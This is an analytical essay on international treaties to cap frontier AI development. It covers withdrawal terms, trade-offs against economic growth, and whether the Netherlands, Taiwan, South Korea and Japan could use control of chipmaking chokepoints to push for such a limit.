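In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) thinks governments will be more willing to sign if they can see how a limit might end. He recommends a five-year term, during which a new organization would propose conditions for raising the limit. If the signatories couldn't agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A government could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken.

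MIRI's proposal would make leaving harder. A state that withdrew would have 12 months to help neutralize its large chip clusters and other assets it could use to build superintelligence. It would still face sanctions or sabotage if it later tried to build superintelligence.

Easy withdrawal suits a government whose supporters fear losing export markets, or one that might lose the next election, but it makes its promise less useful to everyone else. Finke himself worries that developers who expected a limit to expire would spend the final years preparing to scale up. A memory chip maker that had closed production lines because of the agreement would also need much longer than four months to reopen them.

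Finke imagines an agreement that includes NATO's members and China. That would bring in the Netherlands, but Japan, South Korea and Taiwan aren't in NATO and would have to join separately. He expects the signatories to put pressure on other states, which again depends on the leading powers wanting the limit.

### How much growth the plans would give up

These plans treat lost growth differently. Members of the second-tier treaty would accept trade losses, which its drafters think are less bad than extinction, domination by one power or a major war. Scher and colleagues accept that the world would forgo useful AI, but they would let people keep using existing models. LaForge and Orr's tests would reduce growth only slightly if most models passed quickly.

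Barnett thinks governments could prepare for future restraint at relatively small cost now, but that restraint itself would cost more as economies came to depend on AI. South Korea's government, for example, has already planned budgets around income from the chip boom. He also warns that agreement will be harder if more countries develop frontier AI. A successful South Korean model or joint European–Asian programme would therefore add another government that stood to lose from limits.

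Finke makes the assumption that would be hardest for a coalition dependent on economic growth to meet. He supposes that signatories expect unrestricted AI to produce a large, lasting increase in GDP growth, but sign because they fear such AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. A government that held both beliefs might accept a limit, but one that expected the growth without sharing the fear would have a strong reason to refuse.

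Trade penalties could persuade a government that was nearly willing to accept a limit, but they would be much less likely to persuade one that expected huge gains from AI and saw little danger in it.

### Whether the chokepoints make a threat credible

Four second-tier states could cause the leading powers serious trouble, but each has a reason not to:

| State | What it could withhold | When buyers would notice | Main obstacle |
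|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EUV machines and servicing | Slowly for new machines, sooner for servicing | American parts in the machines |
| Taiwan | Manufacturing of leading AI chips | Within months | Need for American protection against China |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Within months | American troops and an American competitor, Micron |
| Japan | Chipmaking machines and materials | Sooner for materials than machines | Dependence on the American alliance |

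Taiwan could interrupt the AI build-out fastest, but doing so would risk the protection it needs to survive. The Netherlands has a stronger monopoly, through ASML's chipmaking machines, and less to fear from a military rival nearby. But chipmakers could keep using the machines they already own, and the United States could respond by restricting the parts ASML needs to build new ones.

None of the four appears to have used its position to limit frontier AI in general. The Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese governments restrict some sales to China but still let their companies supply the American build-out.

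Free-riding explains part of this. If the Netherlands stopped selling EUV machines, ASML would bear much of the cost while everyone shared any reduction in risk. Each of the four also has a reason to wait for another to act, because losing any one essential supplier could slow the whole chain. The state that acted first would be the easiest target for retaliation.

The simplest explanation for these governments' inaction, though, is that they haven't decided they want a limit. If they had tried to get one and failed, we would know that the chokepoints were weak. Since they haven't asked, we know only that they don't currently think a limit is worth the confrontation.

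For now, none of the four could credibly threaten on its own to stop supplying American developers. A joint threat would be stronger, but the four would still need to agree on a ceiling and trust each other not to make separate deals with Washington. Because they depend on American defence, they have little reason to risk relying on each other.

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could more easily attach smaller conditions to their sales. Barnett recommends that governments require new AI chips to report their location securely, and that they supply chipmaking equipment only to countries likely to accept future inspections. Location checks would cost exporters much less than losing American customers, and Washington already wants to stop smuggling. Limits on where equipment can go would also protect established chipmakers from some new competitors. These measures wouldn't slow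 American developers today, but if Washington and Beijing later agreed on a ceiling, the four exporters could help enforce it with the support of their largest buyers.
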